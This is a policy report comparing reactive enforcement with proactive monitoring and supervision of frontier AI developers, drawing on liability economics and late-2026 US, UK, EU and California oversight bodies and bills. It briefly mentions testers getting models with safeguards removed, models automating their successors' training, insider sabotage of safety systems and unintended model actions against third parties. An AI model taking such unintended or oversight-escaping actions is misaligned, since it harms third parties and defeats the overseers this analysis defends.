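# Reactive Enforcement and Proactive Monitoring in the Oversight of Frontier AI

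## What reactive enforcement and proactive monitoring mean

Oversight of frontier AI is the work governments do to watch, and where necessary restrain, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Because the level rises as the technology improves, a model that reached it in 2023 falls far short now, and an authority needs some current information just to know which companies to oversee.

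Reactive enforcement is an investigation, penalty or lawsuit that follows a harm, an incident or a suspected violation. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A court can order a company to produce its records only after somebody has brought a case.

Proactive monitoring is the routine collection and analysis of information before any harm or suspected violation. The US government's AI testing centre, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works this way. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some that developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave the testers versions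 with reduced safeguards or none, because when a model refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals.

Monitoring can go further than testing and include supervision, in which officials have standing rights to a company's non-public information and discretion to act on it. Schuett and colleagues contrast specific rules, which might prescribe the exact protocol for testing a model, with broad principles, for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure. An inspector can check a rule against a list, but officials need discretion to judge whether a company has lived up to a principle, and they have to see a good deal of its work to do so. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, partly because they assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices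 than at writing detailed rules for them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, has proposed a supervisor of roughly this type. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the plan is for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harms.

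Intelligence-style monitoring starts from a question, such as how close a rival state is to a certain capability. Analysts then combine many sources, including some outside the company, and warn decision-makers. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 set up this kind of work on foreign AI. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, the memorandum makes the Director of National Intelligence the lead for prioritising collection and analysis on adversaries' models, their applications and the policies behind them. A supervisor can act on what it finds, whereas an intelligence analyst warns someone else, who may not act. Using the same methods on American developers would go further and raise its own legal problems.

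### Collecting and compelling

Arguments about these approaches tend to merge the question of when an overseer may collect information with the question of when it may compel a developer to act. Here, compelling a developer means making it change what it does, by holding back a model or adding a safeguard, or making it pay a penalty for what it did. A legal duty to hand over documents is also compulsory, but this report counts it as collecting information because it leaves the developer free to build and release what it likes.

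| | May compel only after harm or violation | May compel before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Collects early | California's SB 53: developers disclose their safety practices in advance; penalties follow a violation | The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed UK regulator: tests models and sets conditions for release |
| Collects late | Negligence and product-liability law: evidence and damages both follow an injury | The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring: the practice is illegal from the outset; authorities investigate suspected cases |

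California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) shows how much the two choices can differ. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law has companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. Companies disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the means to verify their claims. No official has to approve a model before its release.

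The federal arrangement goes further in the same direction, collecting information early without compulsion at any stage. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 offers national security agencies an early look at the most cyber-capable models during a 30-day window. Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

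Proposals in the early-and-early cell vary widely in what they would require. The Ada Lovelace Institute's regulator would attach conditions to release. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law from a campaign group, would ban the development of artificial superintelligence in Britain and create monitoring powers to keep the ban effective. Objecting to the ban is not in itself a reason to object to the testing.

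Governments can also compel companies early while collecting little information from them. The EU's ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or traits in ways that lead to unjustified mistreatment) binds every company from the start, and companies file no routine reports to show that they are obeying it. The ban covers a use of AI, not the training of frontier models, but a legislature could ban some kind of training in the same way. A less clear example is the power UK ministers want to bar a technology supplier from critical sectors, possibly in secret. The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, said the powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises" (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers would presumably want some intelligence about the supplier first, but the power as Martin describes it does not depend on the supplier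 having reported anything.

Some measures are hard to classify. In October 2026 the British government tabled an amendment to the same bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent repeats, which would be late collection. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a new clause in the bill gives the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Much will depend on the secondary legislation due to follow.

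So collecting information early does not entail restricting models early. Whether it makes restriction more likely is a harder question, and developers have some reason to ask it. Horizon notes that within weeks of the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The testing centre is part of the same department. A company deciding how much to show the testers therefore has to consider the department's export-control powers, even though the testing agreement itself confers no powers.

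### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to act face what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so quickly, acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society open to serious harm.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the problems with regulating early and with waiting. Most early proposals have to rely on projections because robust evidence does not yet exist, and a rule based on a projection may target the wrong thing. Schuett and colleagues add that specific rules can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Egan, Michaels and Withers also argue that safeguards take time to develop, so a government that starts work only once a threat is plain will have nothing ready when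 it needs it.

Egan and colleagues also argue that waiting can produce bad rules. They point to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which in their account derailed nuclear energy for decades, and expect a catastrophic AI incident to bring a similar backlash. If they are right, a developer who wants light regulation should want the state to act before a disaster. The analogy is imperfect because rising construction costs also hurt nuclear power, but the general worry about laws written in a panic seems sound.

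A popular approach is to gather evidence before deciding how to regulate. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues read SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for future policy. In 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments needed to understand AI better before they could regulate it effectively. Egan and colleagues want the US government to build "situational awareness", the ability to detect and analyse new capabilities and risks, without heavy regulation. They also want officials to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

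This eases the dilemma by making it less dangerous to wait, since a government with good information is less likely to be taken by surprise. But somebody must still decide how much evidence is enough, and have the authority to act on it. In a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards.

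The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when government and company safety assessments differ. Suppose government testers conclude that a model could help a novice attack a power grid, but the developer's own testers judge its safeguards adequate. An overseer that can only collect information could then do no more than warn the developer or the public.

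### The main public overseers in late 2026

The US testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security and help industry write voluntary standards. These tasks include no power to compel. CAISSI also has a duty that is odd for a body that tests the products, which is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

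CAISI is small for its job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The center has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, although NIST was still inviting comments in early December on its draft guidance for evaluators.

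Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a framework for voluntary testing in August but had still not published it in September. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge what the centre now sees or what happens to its findings.

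Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more staff but no more power. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, puts its technical staff at more than 100. On the web page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. The Commons committee states that the Institute "is not a regulator".

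The Institute's access depends on the goodwill of developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this arrangement has come under threat. The Institute was nonetheless testing the latest generation of models in October, after work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the same announcement, the Cabinet Office promised to look at how companies might report near misses.

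The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis. Schuett and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents to the Office. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. California has no single AI regulator. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and its Attorney General can take violators of SB 53 to court.

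| Overseer | Access to information | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| US Center (now CAISSI) | By voluntary agreement; tests some models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | By voluntary cooperation; tests some models before release | None |
| EU AI Office | By law: documents, incident reports and evaluations of models | Through the Commission: fines, required changes, restriction or withdrawal of a model |
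| California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | By law: published safety frameworks and incident reports | Civil penalties after a violation; no approval before release |

### The information in dispute

Overseers and their critics argue over three kinds of information. Compute is the most tangible, because it requires chips and data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. The AI Act and SB 53 use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to decide which models deserve special attention. Their thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. Egan and colleagues put the US share of the world's computing power at 74.4 percent, and private companies own almost 94 percent of that share, so a government generally has to ask them how they use it.

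Capability trends concern what models can do and how fast that is changing. Egan and colleagues give an example from software engineering. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a person about five minutes, and GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes. Anyone can plot such figures for public models, but the models that matter most for early warning may be ones that only their developer has used.

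Developer conduct covers how a company's staff test a model, whether managers keep the company's published safety commitments, and what they do when a system misbehaves. ARI and its co-signatories complain that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into this conduct. Developers can also keep this information to themselves most easily, since it is held in internal messages, test logs and employees' memories.

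## The case for acting after harm or violation

People who prefer reactive enforcement argue that a government knows more after an accident than before it. A court hearing a claim can examine the injury, the victim and the chain of events, while an official writing a safety rule beforehand has only a forecast, which may be little better than a guess.

Supporters of acting after harm also want companies to choose their own precautions. If the law makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, the developer can decide whether to spend money on longer testing, staff who watch for misuse or a delayed release. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington research centres ran in 2023, reported that government agencies lacked capacity on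 AI and that mature practices for managing frontier risks did not yet exist. Officials can hardly require the best method before anyone knows what it is. But neither work argues for leaving companies alone. Toner and Fist suggested a government registry of large models, and Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.

Another advantage of acting after harm is due process. A company facing a lawsuit learns the accusation, sees the evidence, and can respond and appeal. A supervisor with broad discretion may privately pressure a company over an unproven danger, and the company has reason not to complain because it must deal with the same supervisor next year. Toner and Fist also mention the risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Judges are probably harder to capture because they hear cases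 from every industry.

Finally, a government that acts after harm needs to know less about a company's internal operations than one that monitors it, although how much less depends on the liability rule. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the two basic rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so a court must establish only the harm and its cause. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, so the court must also determine what care was reasonable and what the company did. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. A negligence case against a frontier developer would therefore involve its test logs and internal messages, but only after an injury and only as far as the case required.

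The prospect of paying damages affects a firm's decisions before any harm occurs. In Shavell's basic model, a firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes keeps adding precautions until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. This amount of care is also best for society.

### Koonin on the limits of regulating development

Early regulation might also fail even if officials knew what to require. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how employers or hospitals use AI. He argues that controlling the development of more capable models is much harder because compliance is difficult to verify, countries pursue their own interests and the technology has benefits.

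Inspectors can often find a nuclear weapons programme because it needs large plants and rare materials. Koonin thinks AI training leaves no comparable trace. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone who holds a finished model can copy it in seconds. Governments also tend to abandon agreements once compliance becomes expensive, as he says they have done with greenhouse gases, and the military value of AI gives them a stronger reason to cheat. At home, doctors, farmers and software developers gain from better models, so he expects that no administration will be able to hold back development for long.

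The verification argument is stronger against a global treaty than against domestic oversight of a few large companies. Koonin writes that for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". That may be enough to build a capable model, but Toner and Fist noted that developers trained frontier models on tightly connected clusters of leading chips, in large data centres run by a few companies.

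Koonin also doubts that governments could control AI developers as firmly as they control banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its work or release its models openly. This worry is fair, but it applies equally to liability, because a company that leaves the country also makes its assets harder for the courts to reach. Under either approach, the state's remaining leverage is that the company still wants American customers.

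Koonin also supports some government oversight before lawsuits arise. He would require developers to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a designated government body. He sees "genuine merit" in examiners like those who supervise banks. He objects to requiring approval before release and to any claim that domestic rules can control AI worldwide. These objections count more against constraining developers early than against collecting information from them early.

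### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out the best-known economic framework for choosing between liability after harm and regulation before it. It compares the two on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Private parties often know more than the state. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of somebody chopping down a backyard tree that might hit a neighbour's garage, a tree no authority could know much about. A frontier developer has a similar advantage, because its staff trained the model and watch it in use. But Koonin notes that large neural networks are opaque even to the people who build them. Government weapons experts may also be better than the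 developer at judging whether a model's answers would help somebody make a nerve agent.

Shavell also considered dangers that a regulator knows about but firms underestimate. If the true harm is much larger than firms expect, regulation works better than liability, because a firm will not spend money to avoid a lawsuit it does not foresee. This matters for AI because a developer's managers may believe the danger is small.

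Developers' limited ability to pay counts more clearly against relying on liability. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it has done, and Shavell thinks the problem is common even among large firms. His examples include collapsed dams and nuclear accidents. A frontier developer could probably pay for the injuries in a typical product-liability case, but not for a pandemic or a long power grid failure. The company's market value before a disaster would overstate what victims could collect, since much of that value rests on future profits that the disaster might wipe out.

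Victims may also never sue, because they may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or it may appear years later or be spread across so many people that a lawsuit isn't worthwhile for any one of them. Parents who sue over a chatbot, as Adam Raine's did, know which product to name, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Even if it does, the developer can reply that the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

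Liability appears cheaper to run than regulation, because the state and the parties spend nothing on litigation until harm occurs, while a regulator costs money every year. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. For frontier AI, running costs seem to me the least important factor, because there are few developers to watch and a testing centre costs very little compared with the harms in question.

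Shavell concluded that society generally leaves ordinary accidents to liability and regulates serious hazards to health and the environment directly, and that this division is sensible. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot giving one customer ruinous advice resembles an ordinary accident, but a model helping someone build a biological weapon has almost every feature that led Shavell to favour regulation.

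### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that would do $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. This would reduce society's expected harm by half a percent of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year, so the precaution is worth buying.

Now suppose the firm has assets of $50 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected payments by only half a percent of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion. A firm that considered only its expected payments would not spend the $2 billion, even if a court was certain to find it liable. If victims could trace only half of such disasters to their cause, the saving would fall to $0.125 billion.

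Shavell's 1983 model puts this in general terms. A firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to make the following sum as small as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *q* is the chance that the firm is sued for the harm, *h* is the size of the harm, *y* is the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the last two. Society would want the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two sums match only when a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full.

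A common remedy for untraced harm is to raise the damages. If victims can trace only half of the harms, a court can double the award in the cases it hears, so that the firm's expected payment equals the harm it causes. The table shows when this works.

| Firm's assets | Share of disasters traced | Damages | Firm's yearly saving | Does the $2 billion precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to pay any award | All | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
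| Enough to pay any award | Half | $500 billion | $1.25 billion | No |
| Enough to pay any award | Half | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| $50 billion | All | $500 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| $50 billion | Half | $500 billion | $0.125 billion | No |
| $50 billion | Half | $1 trillion | $0.125 billion | No |

Doubling the damages corrects the rich firm's incentive but doesn't change the poorer firm's, because the poorer firm would already lose everything it has. For the precaution to pay, a firm would need $400 billion in assets if victims could trace every disaster to it. If they could trace only half, it would need $800 billion and a court willing to double the damages.

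Managers also have motives that the model leaves out. They fear prison, disgrace and the loss of their company, and some care about the victims. A real firm might therefore buy the precaution anyway, but the threat of damages would be only a small part of its reason.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Liability also depends on somebody noticing a harm and complaining about it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) examines the same dependence in the US Congress, which has to oversee federal agencies that it cannot watch closely. In what the paper calls police-patrol oversight, legislators look for misconduct by examining a sample of an agency's activities. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and respond when somebody does.

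McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators rationally prefer alarms to patrols. Patrolling takes time, and most of the conduct it examines turns out to be acceptable. With alarms, the burden of watching an agency falls on people with a stake in its decisions, and a legislator who settles a voter's grievance gets the credit. Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that, on this argument, a Congress that does little patrolling has not necessarily abandoned its duty. Officials may also behave better if they expect an alarm.

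The same reasoning supports reactive enforcement of AI law if the right people can raise the alarm. Users are the most numerous candidates, but their complaints are biased in a way that Cameron and Gordon illustrate with university marking. Students complain when a teaching assistant marks them too low and keep quiet when the mark is too high. Similarly, a chatbot's user will complain when it refuses a harmless request but has no reason to complain when it helps with a dangerous one, and the people endangered by that help are not in the conversation.

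Employees are better placed because they can see a failed test or a missing safeguard before anybody gets hurt. But an employee who speaks out risks their job and perhaps their career, so Toner and Fist listed whistleblower protections among the measures worth investigating. Managers know as much as anyone but have the most to lose from disclosing it. For example, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

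Rival companies have a strong motive to expose each other's failures, much as election challengers have a motive to expose an incumbent's. Cameron and Gordon find that a challenger's warning can inform voters very well if they can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as false. Few outsiders could check a company's claim about a rival's unreleased model.

Alarms can also come too often. Cameron and Gordon describe research on American appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court to a decision it would dislike. If the dissenter has extreme views and dissents too often, the Supreme Court may start to ignore the alerts. Officials could likewise start to ignore warnings from AI companies' most worried employees, and so miss a serious one.

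Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on people to report problems, should work tolerably well for harms that ordinary people suffer and can attribute to a product. For dangers visible only inside a company, the law would have to give someone access and protection before any harm occurred, which already requires some proactive monitoring.

### Insolvency, irreversible harm and the replies

Critics of relying on liability argue that a firm may be unable to pay for the worst harm it could cause, as in the worked example, and that money cannot make up for some harms. Damages cannot bring back the dead, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Defenders respond to the first objection with proposals that would each improve on ordinary negligence law.

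Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what a careful developer would have done. It would also give firms more reason to limit how much risky activity they carry out. Shavell points out that negligence gives them too little reason to do so, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that still happens. He mentions research and development as an activity that courts would find hard to bring under a negligence standard. If a developer tested each model carefully but imposed a growing risk by training many more of them, strict liability would make it count that risk as a cost. But strict liability does not give the firm any more money. The example above already assumed that the firm paid whenever victims traced the harm, and the firm still refused the precaution.

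Compulsory insurance tackles the shortage of money. If the firm in the example had to insure against the whole $500 billion, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $5 billion a year without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. Spending $2 billion would then save the firm $2.5 billion in premiums. The law would have to require the insurance, because a firm gains little by insuring against losses that would otherwise fall on strangers.

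This depends on the insurer knowing how careful the firm is. Shavell warns that if insurers cannot observe care, full coverage can leave a firm with little reason to take care. An AI insurer would therefore want to inspect its client's tests and safeguards, which would make it a private monitor. Some defenders of liability may welcome that, since a private insurer stands to lose its own money if it inspects badly. But the inspections would still be monitoring before harm, and the insurer would have to be able to pay $500 billion. If no insurer would sell the policy, a strict requirement to hold one would amount to a ban.

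Punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, can make up for harms that escape detection, but in their usual form they cannot get more from a bankrupt firm. To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the disaster that the same kind of failure might have caused. Suppose a kind of failure causes a hundred $1 billion incidents for every $500 billion disaster. The firm in the example could not pay $450 billion of the disaster's cost, so courts would spread that amount across the smaller cases, adding $4.5 billion to each award. With only ten incidents per disaster, they would add $45 billion to each award, and the first would nearly ruin the firm.

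I find this the most promising of the replies, because it makes a developer pay for danger while it can still afford to. But the court would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which is awkward because the case for waiting began from the claim that such estimates are guesses. The proposal also fails if no smaller incidents come before the disaster.

These replies address irreversible harm only by preventing it, so they have to work the first time. That is a strong reason to add some safety rules, and Shavell's model supports combining liability with regulation. In a numerical example, he supposed that accidents at different firms would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and that a regulator that could not tell the firms apart had to set one standard for all. When firms had assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of facing a suit, liability alone did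 better than regulation alone, but a combination did best. The regulator could set a lower standard than it would need under regulation alone, because liability pushed the more dangerous firms to exceed it.

In Shavell's model, regulation alone did as well as regulation combined with liability when assets fell to $60,000 and the chance of a suit fell to 50 percent. The exact figures depend on how Shavell modelled accidents, but liability probably deters a firm even less when its assets cover only a tenth of the harm it might do. A legislature that adopts safety rules for such disasters need not give up liability for smaller harms. Shavell notes that a firm can generally still be sued after meeting every regulatory requirement.

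## The case for continuous supervision by a civilian regulator

When Shavell recommended combining safety rules with liability, he assumed a regulator that could choose a sensible standard. Nobody yet knows what a good standard for frontier AI would contain. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research group GovAI, Wills proposes supervision, which could start without such a standard. Supervisors would use their ongoing access to a developer's information to decide whether to offer advice, require a change, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

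Wills takes the idea from banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, question employees at every level and examine new products before they reach the market. Regulators without such rights usually have to open an investigation to get this material, so they must already suspect something.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could actually work. There is a good case that frontier AI meets the first condition, at least for catastrophic harm, because the threat of paying damages deters developers too little and detailed rules go out of date. It is harder to show that supervision would work, because that depends on whether officials can understand what developers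 show them.

### From a compute threshold to a revoked licence

Wills would begin by legally prohibiting companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would use the threshold to decide which companies to watch, not to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. A mistake in setting the threshold would therefore do less harm than under a law that banned every model above it, because a harmless company above the threshold would have to write reports but could keep building.

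Under continuous supervision, a developer would send the regulator regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Suppose one report shows that a model so far used only by the company's engineers has become much better at finding flaws in software. The supervisor could ask for the full test results and a list of who can use the model. If the answers were vague, the supervisor could interview the testers and sit in on the meeting where managers discuss a release. The supervisor could do all of this without evidence that the company had broken a rule.

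If the safeguards looked sound, the supervisor might do nothing more. If another developer had found a better way to spot hackers among its users, the supervisor might pass the method on. Wills expects supervisors to spend their early years spreading good practice like this. If the safeguards had a serious gap, the supervisor could require the company to fix it before release. Officials could also stagger a release, so that hospitals and power companies had time to repair their software before everybody else got the model.

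The supervisor in this example acts while the model is still inside the company. A regulator that tested models only before release could miss one that a developer had used internally for months. During that time someone could steal it, or the company could use it to automate the training of its successor. Wills argues that supervisors would learn of such models early, and that the decision to deploy a risky one would no longer depend on the company's judgement alone.

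Gradual escalation also gives companies a reason to cooperate, because those that answer frankly can earn lighter treatment. But the incentive is weaker if supervisors cannot tell a frank answer from an evasive one. A developer's staff would far outnumber its supervisors, who would have to rely heavily on the company's own summaries.

### Frequent contact with a few firms

Supporters of this approach want officials to check on developers often. Large American banks send their supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. An AI supervisor could similarly receive automatic alerts from a developer's own monitoring systems, leaving its staff free to ask unscheduled questions and occasionally study something closely, for example by trying to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result.

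Unscheduled questions make the system harder to game. A developer that knows officials will run the same ten tests before every release can prepare its model for them, but preparing for an official who may ask for any document in any week is much harder.

Supervisors also need to know a company well to make sense of its documents. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team that followed one AI developer for years would learn how its research groups work and whose objections its managers tend to ignore, and might notice when a routine report left something out. The team might not need offices at the company. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own buildings, while American nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants because the hazard is physical.

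A government can afford to supervise only a few companies this closely. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A team of 20 for each would require 100 people, about as many technical staff as Britain's AI Security Institute already has. At an assumed cost of $400,000 per person a year, which allows for high salaries, the total would be $40 million. That is four times what the US testing centre receives, but very little for the companies, which could pay for it through fees as banks do. If fifty companies reached the frontier, the regulator would have to supervise most of them less closely.

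### Supervising companies rather than models

The compute threshold may be the weakest part of Wills's design, though he also allows for other technical measures. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should select companies by their own characteristics, such as their annual spending on AI research or computing power, rather than by how much compute went into a particular model.

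One of the main examples in the case for continuous supervision is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. That month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time to reason. Many people had expected the company's next advance to come from a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

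Training compute is also hard to define. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and a law would have to state whether that computation counts. It would also have to state whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but expect companies to arrange their training to stay just under the legal threshold. Regulators might then spend their time checking compute totals without making anyone safer.

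Spending is a cruder measure than training compute, but it suits supervision better. A developer could spend $5 billion a year on research and train a dozen powerful models without meeting a compute trigger, if each model fell slightly below the threshold. A spending trigger would cover that developer and let officials look at activities that have little to do with any one model, such as how the company protects its research secrets or watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

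Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, and think the main task for now is arguably to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Their trigger would therefore work with either Wills's supervisors or a much lighter disclosure law.

A spending trigger would miss a small company that had copied a dangerous capability cheaply. It would also need to count spending across a whole corporate group, or a developer could avoid it by shifting spending to an affiliate. Congress has considered a revenue test in a June 2026 draft, which applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Revenue is easy to check, but a new lab can spend billions before it sells anything, so spending is probably the better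 test.

### Whether to grant powers in advance

The situational awareness that Egan, Michaels and Withers propose resembles the information-gathering half of Wills's model. Like them, Wills wants the government to build expertise and early-warning systems while it holds off on rigid rules. But he would give officials their powers from the start and have them use those powers sparingly, whereas Egan and colleagues would keep a plan for compulsion in reserve in case voluntary cooperation failed.

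Congress's slow pace is an argument against waiting to grant supervisory powers. The core of the June draft was introduced as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, after seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) describes as fast, but Congress has still not passed the bill. If a developer stopped cooperating, officials could lose sight of its work for many months while legislators debated the reserve plan. Granting the powers early therefore seems safer, provided somebody can restrain the officials who hold them.

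### The federal proposals of late 2026

Members of Congress have now written three serious proposals to give the government such powers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Anthropic circulated its own, narrower bill among lawmakers in October.

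| Proposal | Who tests | What a release depends on | Who can block a model | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting safety standards set by the government | The Commerce Secretary | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | The government, including by refusing approval | None |
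| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government | None |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | No court order against it | A judge, at the department's request | Overrides some |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Wills describes. Its evaluators would test models before developers deployed them, even internally. Officials could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' outline, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes incident reports and civil penalties. Developers would also be liable for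 unintended actions their models took against third parties, so the Act would combine regulation with liability, much as Shavell suggested.

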